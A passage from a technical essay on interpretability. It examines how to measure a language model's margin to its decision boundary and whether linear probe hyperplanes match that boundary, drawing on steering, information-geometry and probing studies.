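One way to improve the estimate is to move to the boundary point predicted by the linear approximation, recompute g and its gradient, and repeat. This corrects mild curvature, but it fails here because the first step goes far past the boundary to a place where the slope is nearly zero. A line search is safer. It moves along a fixed direction until the answer changes, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the crossing. The researcher can search both along the gradient and towards recorded activations that lead to the other answer. Every crossing gives an upper limit on the true distance.

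These distances depend on the scale of the activations, as the distance to a probe's hyperplane does. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes dividing each margin at a hidden layer by the layer's total variance. Variance is in squared units, so the divisor should be its square root to cancel a change of scale.

The whitened version of the first-order distance is |g|/√(∇g·Σ∇g), where the denominator is approximately the standard deviation of g over the activations used to estimate the covariance matrix Σ. If those activations come from rewordings of the passage, the researcher can run the model on the rewordings and measure how much g varies. This measurement doesn't require a gradient, and it includes the effects of rewording on every position. For a state defined by an answer, dividing |g| by the measured standard deviation gives a margin in units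 of ordinary variation, without requiring a distance in activation space.

### States with several faces

A model that can produce any token has many boundaries. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) describes how choosing the most probable token divides the final activation space into one region per token. If all the unembedding vectors have the same length and there are no biases, each activation belongs to the token with the nearest vector. Whether or not these conditions hold, the region for "True" is where "True" has a higher logit than every other token, so the region can have a separate flat face for each other token.

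A state's margin is its distance to the nearest point where the model's answer changes. Suppose final activations vary only in a single number x, and the logits are x for "True", −x for "False" and 1 for "Unsure". The model answers "True" if x is above 1, "False" if it is below −1, and "Unsure" in between. At x = 1.5, the distance to the true–false hyperplane at x = 0 is 1.5, but the model switches to "Unsure" once x falls by 0.5, and to "False" once x falls by 2.5. The distance to the true–false hyperplane therefore overstates the margin of "True" and understates how far the activation is from "False".

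Liu and Qin proved the general version of the second point. The distance to the hyperplane between the current class and another class is at most the distance to that other class's region, and the two are equal for the nearest hyperplane. The nearest hyperplane needn't belong to the second most probable token. If one competitor is 2 logits behind with a difference vector of length 0.5, and another is 3 logits behind with a difference vector of length 1.5, the distances to their hyperplanes are 4 and 2.

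In the example, the regions for "True" and "False" share no face, because "Unsure" always lies between them. Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, checks for this by looking for the closest point where two classes tie and no third class scores higher. If no such point exists, the method instead finds the closest point where the target class wins or ties for first place. A forced choice between "True" and "False" avoids this problem by ignoring every other token, so it measures which of the two the model prefers even where the model would have answered "Unsure".

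The researcher may also decide that a model treats a statement as true only if the model affirms it when asked in several different ways. Each question adds a boundary, and the margin is again the distance to the nearest one.

### What sampling does to the boundary

Language models often sample their next token from a probability distribution. If only A and B are possible, the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)), where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The two answers are equally probable at g = 0 at any temperature, so sampling does not move this boundary, but the probability of A now rises gradually with g instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at the boundary.

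At g = 2, the model answers A 98% of the time at temperature 0.5, 88% at temperature 1 and 73% at temperature 2. At temperature 1, both answers have at least a 10% chance wherever |g| is below about 2.2. In the example where a difference of 2 corresponds to a distance of 4, this band extends 4.4 units on each side of the hyperplane. The same activation, 4 units inside the "True" region, therefore leads to "False" about one time in eight.

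In a test of Williamson's argument, a model could easily have given a wrong self-report even if its internal state could not easily have been different. The experimenter can avoid confusing the two by recording probabilities instead of sampled answers.

For longer answers, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, define a generative model's decision boundary as the set of prompts for which the two most probable complete responses are equally probable. They estimate that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has about 10^169,790 possible responses, too many to compare, so they sample a limited number for each prompt and square the difference in log probability between the two most probable samples. A value near zero means that the prompt is close to the boundary.

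This definition applies to prompts, so it doesn't give a distance in activation space. It also counts a tie between "Yes, that's true" and "Yes, it's true" as a boundary, although both responses mean the same thing. To study whether a model treats a statement as true, we would need to group responses by meaning and add up the probabilities in each group.

Sampling can move a boundary between groups. Suppose one response affirms the statement with probability 0.4, and two others deny it with probability 0.3 each. Always choosing the most probable response gives an affirmation, but sampling gives a denial 60% of the time. When a researcher measures a state through free-form answers, the boundary's position therefore depends on how the model generates text as well as on its activations.

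### A metric from the model's output distribution

Neither the output hyperplane nor its traced-back version determines how to measure distance. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that two final activations are close if they lead to similar next-token probabilities. They measure the difference between the two sets of probabilities with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a small change v in the final activation, the divergence is approximately ½v·Hv, where H is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's current token probabilities.

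Unlike the causal inner product, which applies one covariance matrix everywhere, this metric changes with the model's prediction. If only A and B have any probability, and A has probability p, the squared length of v is

v·Hv = p(1 − p)[(u_A − u_B)·v]².

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the boundary and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A step of the same Euclidean size is therefore about five times as long at the boundary as where the model is 99% confident.

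To find the distance to the boundary, we add up the lengths of many small steps. In the two-answer case, this gives

information distance = 2·arctan(tanh(|g|/4)).

| Answer-logit difference | Probability of A | Information distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1.56 |

The distance can never exceed π/2, or about 1.57, and it does not depend on the length of u_A − u_B. It ranks activations in the same order as |g| but puts all very confident answers at nearly the same distance from the boundary. This makes sense as a measure of how different the outputs are, but it is less convincing as a margin for error, because moving g from 10 to 0 may require twice as large a disturbance as moving it from 5 to 0.

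Information geometry matters more for a probe, because its w may point in a different direction from u_A − u_B. The geometry changes which point on the probe's hyperplane is closest, though the hyperplane itself stays put. Park and colleagues note that w is a rule for scoring activations, and that moving activations along w assumes a Euclidean metric. They prove that the way to reach a given probe score with the smallest KL divergence is to move the model's average unembedding vector, weighted by token probability, in the direction of w. When they used this method to change a verb to its third-person form in Gemma-3-4B, probability moved from "maintain" to "maintains". Adding w directly gave probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way.

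Because H varies, two activations at the same Euclidean distance from a probe's hyperplane can have different information distances, and an activation that is farther away in Euclidean distance can be closer in information distance. If the model is nearly certain of its next token, H is close to zero in most directions. An activation may then cross the hyperplane with almost no effect on the prediction, so a large Euclidean distance would be a misleading sign of a secure state.

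The theory assumes that the concept's probability is constant within the probe's hyperplane and within each hyperplane parallel to it. Park and colleagues call this a stringent requirement and say that nothing guarantees that it holds away from the probe's training data.

At earlier layers, researchers replace H with JᵀHJ, where J is the Jacobian of the final activation with respect to h. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computed this metric exactly for GPT-2 Small. At every layer tested, it differed by more than 97% from the closest multiple of the Euclidean metric, and its effective number of dimensions was 2% to 17% of the total.

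Wang and colleagues also compared steering methods that changed verb forms by the same amount. In GPT-2 Small, replacing this metric with the Euclidean one disturbed unrelated predictions 1.30 times as much in the median case. At the early and middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models, the factors were 1.79 and 2.45. The difference was not significant at the deepest layers tested in those models.

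In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) tested whether the metric predicts the effect of small activation changes on the output. Across 11 models and three depths, the ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Lengths measured with the metric stay the same under any invertible change of activation coordinates that leaves the outputs unchanged.

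Output-based distances are attractive for comparing models. Picozzi ranked pairs of contexts by the distance between their predictions, and the rankings from different models had an average correlation of 0.88. Ranking by the distance between middle-layer activations gave 0.62.

The same metric can help a researcher choose which position to probe. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) uses the part of the metric that belongs to each token to estimate how much the prediction depends on that token. If this value were close to zero at the full stop, small changes there would have little effect on the model's answer, and the researcher would have reason to probe elsewhere.

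However, all these measurements concern the next token. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification* found that disrupting some directions in the residual stream didn't change the output until several tokens later. A metric based on the next token gives such directions very little length, even if they matter to the answer as a whole.

### Which internal states have a boundary

If we define "treats the statement as true" by a forced choice, a boundary must exist by continuity. When one activation leads to "True" and another leads to "False" in the same context, g must be zero somewhere on the line between them. Researchers still need to test whether the boundary is sharp and whether it stays in roughly the same place when they reword the question. If it moves, it belongs more to a particular question than to a general state of believing the statement.

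Janiak and colleagues provide evidence that some boundaries are sharp. In models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, they gradually moved the activations after the first layer from those of one prompt to those of another. One dissimilar pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text ending in "in" instead of "very", while a similar pair ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". In the smallest model, the output changed abruptly between the dissimilar prompts but almost steadily between the similar ones. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training, while the output of untrained models changed almost steadily.

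The main measure was the distance between final activations, which can include changes that don't affect the answer. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) describes a small classifier with two hidden numbers, only one of which affects its output. Because of the other number, the hidden layer is about twice as sensitive to the input at a point away from the decision boundary as it is on the boundary. Janiak and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that the answer-logit difference followed a similar pattern for three dissimilar pairs.

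The results may not extend to the running case. The prompts differed in which word came next, and none tested whether the model treated a statement as true. The jumps were smoother when the researchers changed activations after the seventh layer, and Gemma models were an exception. A researcher could repeat the experiment with activations from a strong and a weak supporting passage, recording g at each step. A steady change in g would mean that the boundary has no special role in the model beyond determining which answer is more probable.

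Some states have no behavioural definition apart from a self-report. Lindsey, for example, added concept vectors to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The "yes" and "no" logits define a boundary for the report. If we also use it as the boundary of the state, the report is correct by definition, and we cannot test self-knowledge.

To show that the state has its own boundary, the researcher needs to find a change in something other than the report. She could gradually strengthen the injected vector and check whether the model's word choices or its answers to other questions switch at some strength. If several of these switched at nearly the same strength, that would be evidence of a boundary independent of the report. If they changed steadily or switched at widely different strengths, she could still measure the injection's strength, but she would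 have to choose a cutoff herself.

Labels for a state such as mood usually depend on a cutoff chosen by the labeller, who might rate texts from 1 (gloomy) to 7 (cheerful) and count those above 4 as cheerful. The position of the probe's hyperplane depends on that cutoff, so raising it to 5 would move the hyperplane. The model may represent cheerfulness as a matter of degree, with each increase making cheerful words slightly more probable and no point at which its behaviour switches.

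The researcher can test for a boundary by moving activations along the mood direction in small steps and measuring the output logits in many contexts. A jump that recurred at the same level of cheerfulness would suggest that the model has its own boundary, regardless of where the labeller put the cutoff. Logits are better than probabilities for this test because probabilities follow an S-shaped curve even when logits change steadily.

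If there is no jump, errors near the cutoff are hard to interpret. Suppose the model reports being cheerful whenever its activation corresponds to a rating above 3.5, while the labeller's cutoff is 4. Every report of cheerfulness between 3.5 and 4 counts as an error, even if the model distinguishes levels of cheerfulness perfectly and only applies a lower cutoff for the word "cheerful" than the labeller does.

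## Whether the probe's hyperplane matches the model's boundary

A truth probe can match a model's answers on nearly every statement while relying on different information. Suppose the true statements in a training set tend to pair names that often appear together in ordinary text, such as "Lima" and "Peru". A probe that responds to how familiar the pairing is would do well on held-out statements, even if the model's "True" answers depend on something else.

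A probe learns whatever separates its training labels, which may be a feature that only correlates with truth and that the model does not use when it answers. The distance to the probe's hyperplane may therefore be unsuitable as a margin, because it may not be the distance to the model's own boundary or to anything else the model computes.

Question difficulty is one such correlate. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's final answer to a logic puzzle would be correct, using activations from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning and only responses that had not yet stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758. But on a second set of 1,164 questions, the model's confidence in its own tokens and a few simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the activations did. To hold difficulty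 constant, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question, and the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. The probe detected more than difficulty, so distance to its hyperplane would mix difficulty with whatever else it detected.

### Control tasks and concept removal

An early version of the worry was that a probe might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the activations contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary is given a random part of speech. A probe can succeed at the control task only by memorizing each word's label. They call accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task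 "selectivity".

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network was 97.3% accurate on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. On the second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate on the real task (96.6%) but more selective (31.4 points).

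*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's label. Researchers can reduce this problem by designing controls for the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning lead to success when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For a truth probe, researchers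 could shuffle the labels within each topic.

A selective probe shows that the activations carry information about the labels, but not that the model uses it. Concept-removal tests check whether the model uses the information by deleting it and seeing if the model's behaviour changes. The simplest version subtracts each activation's component along w, which leaves every activation at the same signed distance from the hyperplane. If the model's answers stay the same, the differences in distance were not affecting them. Other directions may still separate the labels, so researchers often train a new probe on the altered activations and repeat the removal until no linear probe beats chance.

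In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses the information a probe detects by removing that information. Shafran and Geva (2026) summarize the result in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, writing that a probe's accuracy need not match the importance of the detected information for behaviour. Removal also deletes anything else that lies along the removed directions. It shows only whether the deleted information mattered, so it can't locate the model's boundary.

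### Weights that cancel noise

A probe's weights can be misleading even if the probe detects exactly the right variable. Suppose the first number in an activation is a truth signal plus the statement's length, and the second number is the length alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the truth signal, so the best probe has w = (1, −1). The second number gets as much weight as the first, although it carries no information about truth on its own.

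Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues raised this problem for classifiers trained on brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). A good classifier gives weight to measurements that only help cancel noise, so large weights do not show where the signal is. Multiplying w by the covariance of the activations gives the "activation pattern", the direction in which activations change with the signal. In the example, if truth and length are uncorrelated, the pattern points along (1, 0). For an LDA probe, the pattern is parallel to the difference between the class means, because multiplying by the covariance undoes the inverse covariance in w.

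The weights and the pattern give different paths to the hyperplane. A statement with a truth signal of 2 and a length of 3 has the activation (5, 3). Following the weights, which are perpendicular to the hyperplane, leads to (4, 4), about 1.41 units away. This removes the truth signal but also raises the encoded length from 3 to 4. Following the pattern leads to (3, 3), which is 2 units away and keeps the length at 3.

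Either path reaches the model's boundary if later layers also subtract the second number from the first. But if they use only the first number and switch answers at zero, the activation starts 5 units from the model's boundary and is still 4 units away at the end of the perpendicular path. We can't tell from Haufe's result which kind of model we have. A model may well cancel noise for the same reason a probe does. The probe's hyperplane would then match the model's boundary, even though activations don't normally move perpendicular to it when the truth value changes.

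### How much a correlate distorts the margin

We can estimate the damage from using a correlate with a simple statistical model. Let p be the probe score and m the variable that determines the model's answer. Suppose that they are jointly Gaussian with correlation r, and that both have a mean of zero, a standard deviation of 1 and a boundary at zero. If an activation has p = d, then m has a mean of rd and a variance of 1 − r². For a positive d, the probability that m is also positive is

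Φ(rd / √(1 − r²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. Here d is a whitened distance that uses the covariance of all the activations.

| Distance d from the probe's hyperplane | r = 0.9 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58% | 54% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 69% | 61% |
| 1 | 98% | 84% | 72% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 98% | 88% |

To be 95% sure that the model and the probe put an activation on the same side, a researcher needs a distance of at least 0.80 standard deviations from the probe's hyperplane if r is 0.9. About 43% of activations are that far away. If r is 0.5, the required distance is 2.85, which only about 0.4% of activations reach. The distance to the probe's hyperplane is also larger than the model's margin on average, because the expected value of m is rd. With r = 0.5, an activation two standard deviations from the probe's hyperplane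 is on average one standard deviation from the model's boundary.

The researcher can estimate r by correlating the probe score with the answer-logit difference. Under the same assumptions, the probe and the model agree on a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of activations, which is 86% for r = 0.9 and 67% for r = 0.5. The comparison has to use the model's answers, not the researcher's labels.

A misplaced threshold adds further error. If the model switches at m = c instead of m = 0, the probability becomes Φ((rd − c)/√(1 − r²)). With r = 0.9 and d = 1, the probability is 98% when c is 0, 82% when c is 0.5, and 41% when c is 1.

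The Gaussian assumption can also mislead, because clearly true and clearly false statements often form two clusters, which can produce a high correlation without any relationship inside either cluster. For example, suppose that p and m both equal 3 for true statements and −3 for false ones, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.9 overall but zero within each class. The probe would predict the model's answers very well but couldn't identify which true statements are closest to the model's boundary. In the experiment with the gradually weakened passage, the researcher should therefore measure the correlation within each series of passages.

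She also can't calculate r from the angle between the two directions alone. If the model's variable is u·h, then r is w·Σu divided by √(w·Σw) × √(u·Σu). This equals the cosine between the directions only after whitening. In the earlier example with two equal entries, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular but give identical scores, so r is 1.

### Where probing and steering work best

Steering can help show whether the model's boundary near an activation is parallel to the probe's hyperplane. If it is, the answer-logit difference should change fastest along the probe's weight vector w. If the difference changes faster in another direction, the two are probably not parallel.

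Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a continuous range of directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Each direction was proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ,

where Δ is the mean difference and Σ is the within-class covariance. This is a form of the shrinkage used for LDA probes, so a small λ gives a direction like that of an LDA probe, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. They tested 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, plus the mean difference itself. Because they had fewer examples than dimensions, the smallest values do not give a true LDA probe.

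Sadeghi and Becker estimated the directions from the activation at the last token of each labelled text, at a layer about 44% of the way through each model. The texts were TruthfulQA questions with true or false answers for truthfulness, and positive and negative Yelp reviews for sentiment. They then tested every direction on held-out questions and reviews, both as a probe and for steering. They used AUROC to score each direction as a probe. To steer, they scaled the direction to a chosen fraction of the activation's norm and added it to the activation from the last prompt token onwards.

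The steering outcome for truthfulness was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false answer. For sentiment, the model read the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the outcome was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

A direction could seem to steer well merely because it disrupts the model more. To prevent this, Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at the same level of side effect, measured as the KL divergence between next-token predictions with and without the intervention on 200 neutral sentences. For each model and concept, they set this level to the side effect of the mean difference at a standard strength. They then tried six strengths for each direction and interpolated between them to find its steering effect at that level.

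The table shows the values of λ that were best or statistically close to best for each use. The last two columns give the steering effect at λ = τ as a share of the mean difference's effect. The main experiment used different texts for probing and steering, and a second experiment matched them more closely.

| Concept and model | Best for probing | Best for steering | Effect at λ = τ, main texts | Effect at λ = τ, matched texts |
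|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 100% | 54% |

The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But in all six cases, the direction that steered best was closer to the mean difference than to the probe's direction. The same pattern appeared with matched texts and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. It also held when Sadeghi and Becker rotated activations instead of adding a vector, in the four cases where rotation reached the required side effect.

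For truthfulness, this is fairly strong evidence that the model's boundary was not parallel to the best probe's hyperplane. The side-effect budget allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as large along the direction at λ = τ as along the mean difference, so the effect per unit of length along the λ = τ direction was even weaker than the main-text percentages suggest. Sadeghi and Becker also predicted the steering effects by assuming that only the component of each push along the mean difference mattered. Across the 14 directions, these predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00 in all six cases. Within this range of directions, the models responded roughly as if their boundaries were perpendicular to the mean difference. A mean-difference probe might therefore give a more relevant distance, even though it classifies less accurately.

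The conclusion is less secure for sentiment. With the main texts, the best probes steered about as well as the mean difference, and some intermediate directions had 27% to 56% more effect. With matched texts, the intermediate directions' advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. Gemma's 130% for truthfulness is also hard to interpret, because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's effect by about two thirds.

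The study covers only three models, and its directions come from a formula rather than trained logistic probes. Its measures average over many prompts, and an answer can become more or less likely without changing which answer the model gives. The model may also use different computations to favor true answers to questions than to judge whether a statement is true.

Sadeghi and Becker also compared answers with narrow and wide margins. They gave the models factual questions, sampled five extra answers to each, and steered the models towards saying that they didn't know. Among questions on which none of the answers was correct, steering raised the abstention rate by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma if at most two samples repeated the original wrong answer. If at least four samples repeated it, the increases were only 5, 4 and 2 points. Inconsistent answers were therefore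 much easier to change. A probe trained to detect whether a correct answer was reachable flagged more of the inconsistent errors, but it separated them from the consistent ones no better than uncertainty about the first answer token did.

### Accurate probes that steered poorly

The labels could explain some of the gap in the truthfulness results, since TruthfulQA's labels record what is true, not what the model treats as true. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *How Language Models Choose Sides* by labelling activations with the model's own behaviour. They gave Llama-3.1-8B one instruction in its system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, and a conflicting one in the user's message. For example, one might be to use a bulleted list and the other to use a numbered list. They recorded which instruction the model followed.

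An LDA probe on the last prompt token predicted the winning instruction with 97% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on the two outcomes. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the wording styles and which instruction came from the system prompt was 80% accurate, so the activations added substantial information. Mean-difference and logistic probes reached 81% and 92%. The three kinds of probe pointed in very different directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.02 to 0.30 in absolute value.

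Balp-Straffon and colleagues then steered the model on four types of conflict. Without steering, it followed the system prompt in 13.2% of its coherent responses. The LDA direction separated the outcomes best at the chosen layer, but adding it raised the figure only to 15.6%. Adding the average of four logistic-regression directions, one trained on each type of conflict, raised it to 53.0%. None of the four worked nearly as well alone, possibly because averaging preserves what the directions share and weakens what is specific to each conflict.

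Labelling with the model's own behaviour is therefore not enough to make a probe's hyperplane match the model's boundary. This evidence comes from only one model and four types of conflict. Even the averaged direction had almost no effect in two of the eight arrangements tested.

A mean-difference direction can also separate two classes without reliably changing the model's behaviour. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the "realization effect", in which people take different risks depending on whether earlier gains and losses are settled or open. They computed a mean-difference direction in Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts. It separated settled from open outcomes on new prompts, but adding it at several strengths did not reliably change the model's bets. The median change was zero at every strength, and the small average change had the same sign whether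 they pushed towards "settled" or "open".

Walsh and Barkett also checked whether the size of the projection onto this direction predicted behaviour without steering. Across all prompts, bets were 84 Swiss francs larger for each standard deviation increase in the projection. After they controlled for the type of scenario and other features of the prompts, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant. Within matched pairs, the change in projection had a correlation of 0.07 with the change in the bet and 0.00 with the change in a separate risk rating. This resembles the example with two clusters, where there is a correlation overall but no relationship among similar cases.

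Despite this result, the model may still use the information, because bets are only one behaviour that could depend on whether an outcome is settled. In a further test, steering in one direction raised the rate at which the model classified scenarios as settled from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering in the other lowered it to 12.0%. These shifts are small, and some prompts accidentally contained the classification instruction twice, but the results suggest that the choice of behaviour matters when looking for a boundary.

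A direction that detects a behavior can also control it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found one such direction in Gemma 2 2B for whether the model wrapped data in code-formatting marks. Probes also perfectly separated questions about real and invented entities, but adding the mean-difference direction made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. A hand-picked detection direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction. Galeone and colleagues warn against using this cosine to predict whether steering will work, because many nearly perpendicular directions can detect the same distinction.

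### Why directions differ in their effects

Shafran and Geva offer an explanation for these differences. They measure how much a small push raises the total probability of words that express a concept, and show that this effect is the product of three factors. Capacity is how much the push changes the output overall. Responsiveness is how much more probable the concept's words can become in that context. Alignment is how well the change in the output favours those words over others.

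Capacity was concentrated in a small part of activation space. Across four models, the median effective number of directions that the output was sensitive to ranged from 23 to 47, or about 1% of the dimensions. Mean-difference directions had 26% more capacity than linear probes, and linear probes had 38% more than random directions. Restricting probes to 128 high-capacity directions lowered median detection accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4% but raised steering scores by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. Standard probes therefore used some directions that helped classification but hardly affected the output.

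This restriction could give a more relevant distance, but not one hyperplane that works in every context. Shafran and Geva also computed the direction that best promoted each concept in each context. In most models, the directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.2 between contexts. A direction taken from another context kept at most 40% of its alignment. If a model's boundary tilts this much between contexts, a fixed hyperplane can match it only on average.

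### What failed steering leaves open

A defender of the probe can reply that steering often creates activations that no text would produce, and later layers may respond badly to them even if they normally use the variable the probe detects. In one of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' settings, 98.3% of responses were repetition loops. Counting those responses would have given an apparent compliance rate of 27.6%, so damage to the model can be mistaken for successful steering as well as for failed steering.

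Small pushes can be too weak to change the model's answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports no ordered effect of steering along a direction that detected truth perfectly. The pushes were at most 8.6% of the length of a typical activation. Before steering, the model answered truthfully in none of these trials, so the experiment could detect only an increase in truthful answers. If an activation starts far inside the model's "False" region, a small push could move it towards the boundary without changing the answer. Recording the answer-logit difference would reveal such movement.

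Later layers could also undo the change by copying the original information back from the supporting passage. For invented entities, Galeone and colleagues attribute the failure of control to a later mechanism that copies the entity's name and overwhelms the signal that the entity is unfamiliar. A researcher can check whether later layers undo the change by training probes at several of them and seeing whether the altered score persists. If the score returns to its original value, the failed intervention is little evidence about whether the model uses the variable.

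These replies make failed steering weaker evidence that a model doesn't use the variable, but they don't show that the hyperplane matches the model's boundary. They are also less convincing for Sadeghi and Becker's results, because other directions with the same side effect did steer the models.

Another reply is that the probe does measure a correlate, but a correlate can still rank cases. In the Gaussian model, if r is positive, the probe is more likely to agree with the language model as d increases. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), for example, used a single score to search for rewordings that would make a model fail multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly. The model failed on 20.0% of the rewordings found, compared with 2.5% of low-risk controls, and within the final set the score ranked failures above successes with an AUROC of 0.886. But the score was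 not sufficient to predict the effect of deliberately changing a direction it left out.

Ranking states by their distance from the probe's hyperplane may be enough to test whether self-reports become less accurate near the model's boundary, although the pattern would be harder to detect if the two distances were only weakly correlated. A probe that partly measures something else could also produce a false pattern. If a truth probe partly measures familiarity, unfamiliar statements may lie near its hyperplane, and the model may report on them inaccurately because they are unfamiliar. The researcher would need to compare statements of similar familiarity before attributing the errors to a small margin.

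### Testing where behaviour flips

The most direct test is to move activations along the perpendicular to the probe's hyperplane and see where the model's answer changes. For an activation with a positive signed distance D, the researcher computes

h(t) = h − t·w/‖w‖

for increasing values of t. The probe predicts a crossing at t = D. She puts h(t) in place of the original activation and uses a line search to find where the answer-logit difference actually changes sign. The test and the probe's training should use the same position, preferably the last token of the question.

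The table shows three possible results for activations at distances of 1, 2 and 3.

| Predicted crossing | Boundaries match | Model's boundary is parallel but shifted | Boundaries do not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 4.5 | no flip |

If the predicted and actual crossings differ by a constant, the probe's direction is right but its bias is wrong, and the researcher can correct the bias. If the model's boundary is flat but tilted at an angle θ to the probe's hyperplane, the path perpendicular to the probe's hyperplane is 1/cos θ times as long as the shortest path to the model's boundary, or about eight times as long at a cosine of 0.12. Where the flip occurs then depends on the activation's other coordinates as well as on D, so changing the bias would not fix the mismatch.

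An equivalent method sets every activation's probe score to each of the same series of values in turn. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used this kind of intervention, which they call projection steering, though they were testing how much it changed behaviour. If the two boundaries match, the model's output should flip at a score of zero for every activation. The less the flipping scores vary, relative to the ordinary spread of scores, the more precisely the probe locates the model's boundary.

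When steering moves a state across the probe's hyperplane, a separate measure of the model's behaviour is needed to tell whether the state also crossed the model's boundary. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports that steering almost always moved a probe's probability into an extreme target range, such as above 99.99%, but this shows only that the intervention controlled the probe's score.

The result would be easier to interpret if the researcher repeated the test from the "False" side and with random directions that have the same side effect on neutral text. If random pushes flip the answer just as early, pushing along w has no special effect on it. She should also check that the altered activations stay close to recorded ones, and compare the perpendicular with a path along the mean difference. If the answer flips at a probe score of zero on both paths, the hyperplane is probably in the right place.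 If neither path flips the answer at zero, the probe is probably measuring a correlate or using the wrong threshold.

Galeone and colleagues' formatting experiment comes closest to this test. When they pushed the model's activations along one direction, the model always used the formatting marks at strengths below 2.5 and never used them above 3.5. The pushes were only 0.6% as long as the activations, and pushes along 100 random directions had no effect. But the direction came from the model's output vectors for the two competing tokens, so it was already likely to be closely linked to the answer. The experiment also measured the strength needed to change behaviour but did not compare it with each activation's distance from a probe's hyperplane.

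The researcher should also run a version without any intervention, in which she weakens the supporting passage in small steps for many statements and records the probe score at which the model's answer switches. If the answer always switches near a score of zero, the hyperplane marks the model's boundary along changes that ordinary text can produce, even if pushing along w has no effect. The score would then show which side of the boundary the model is on and roughly when it will cross. This is relevant to Williamson's margin, which concerns changes that could easily occur. Only the intervention can test whether the perpendicular distance is the size of the change needed to alter the model's answer.

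## Whether distance predicts choices, reaction times and confidence

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they train linear classifiers on recordings of brain activity. A classifier may separate the recordings well, but researchers can rarely push a person's brain activity along w to see whether her answers change. In *Neural Decoding and “Inner” Psychophysics*, Ritchie and Carlson (2016) proposed the neural distance-to-bound approach, a test that needs only behaviour. If the classifier's boundary is close to the one a person uses to decide, she should respond faster to stimuli that evoke brain activity farther from the classifier's boundary.

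### Why distance should predict speed

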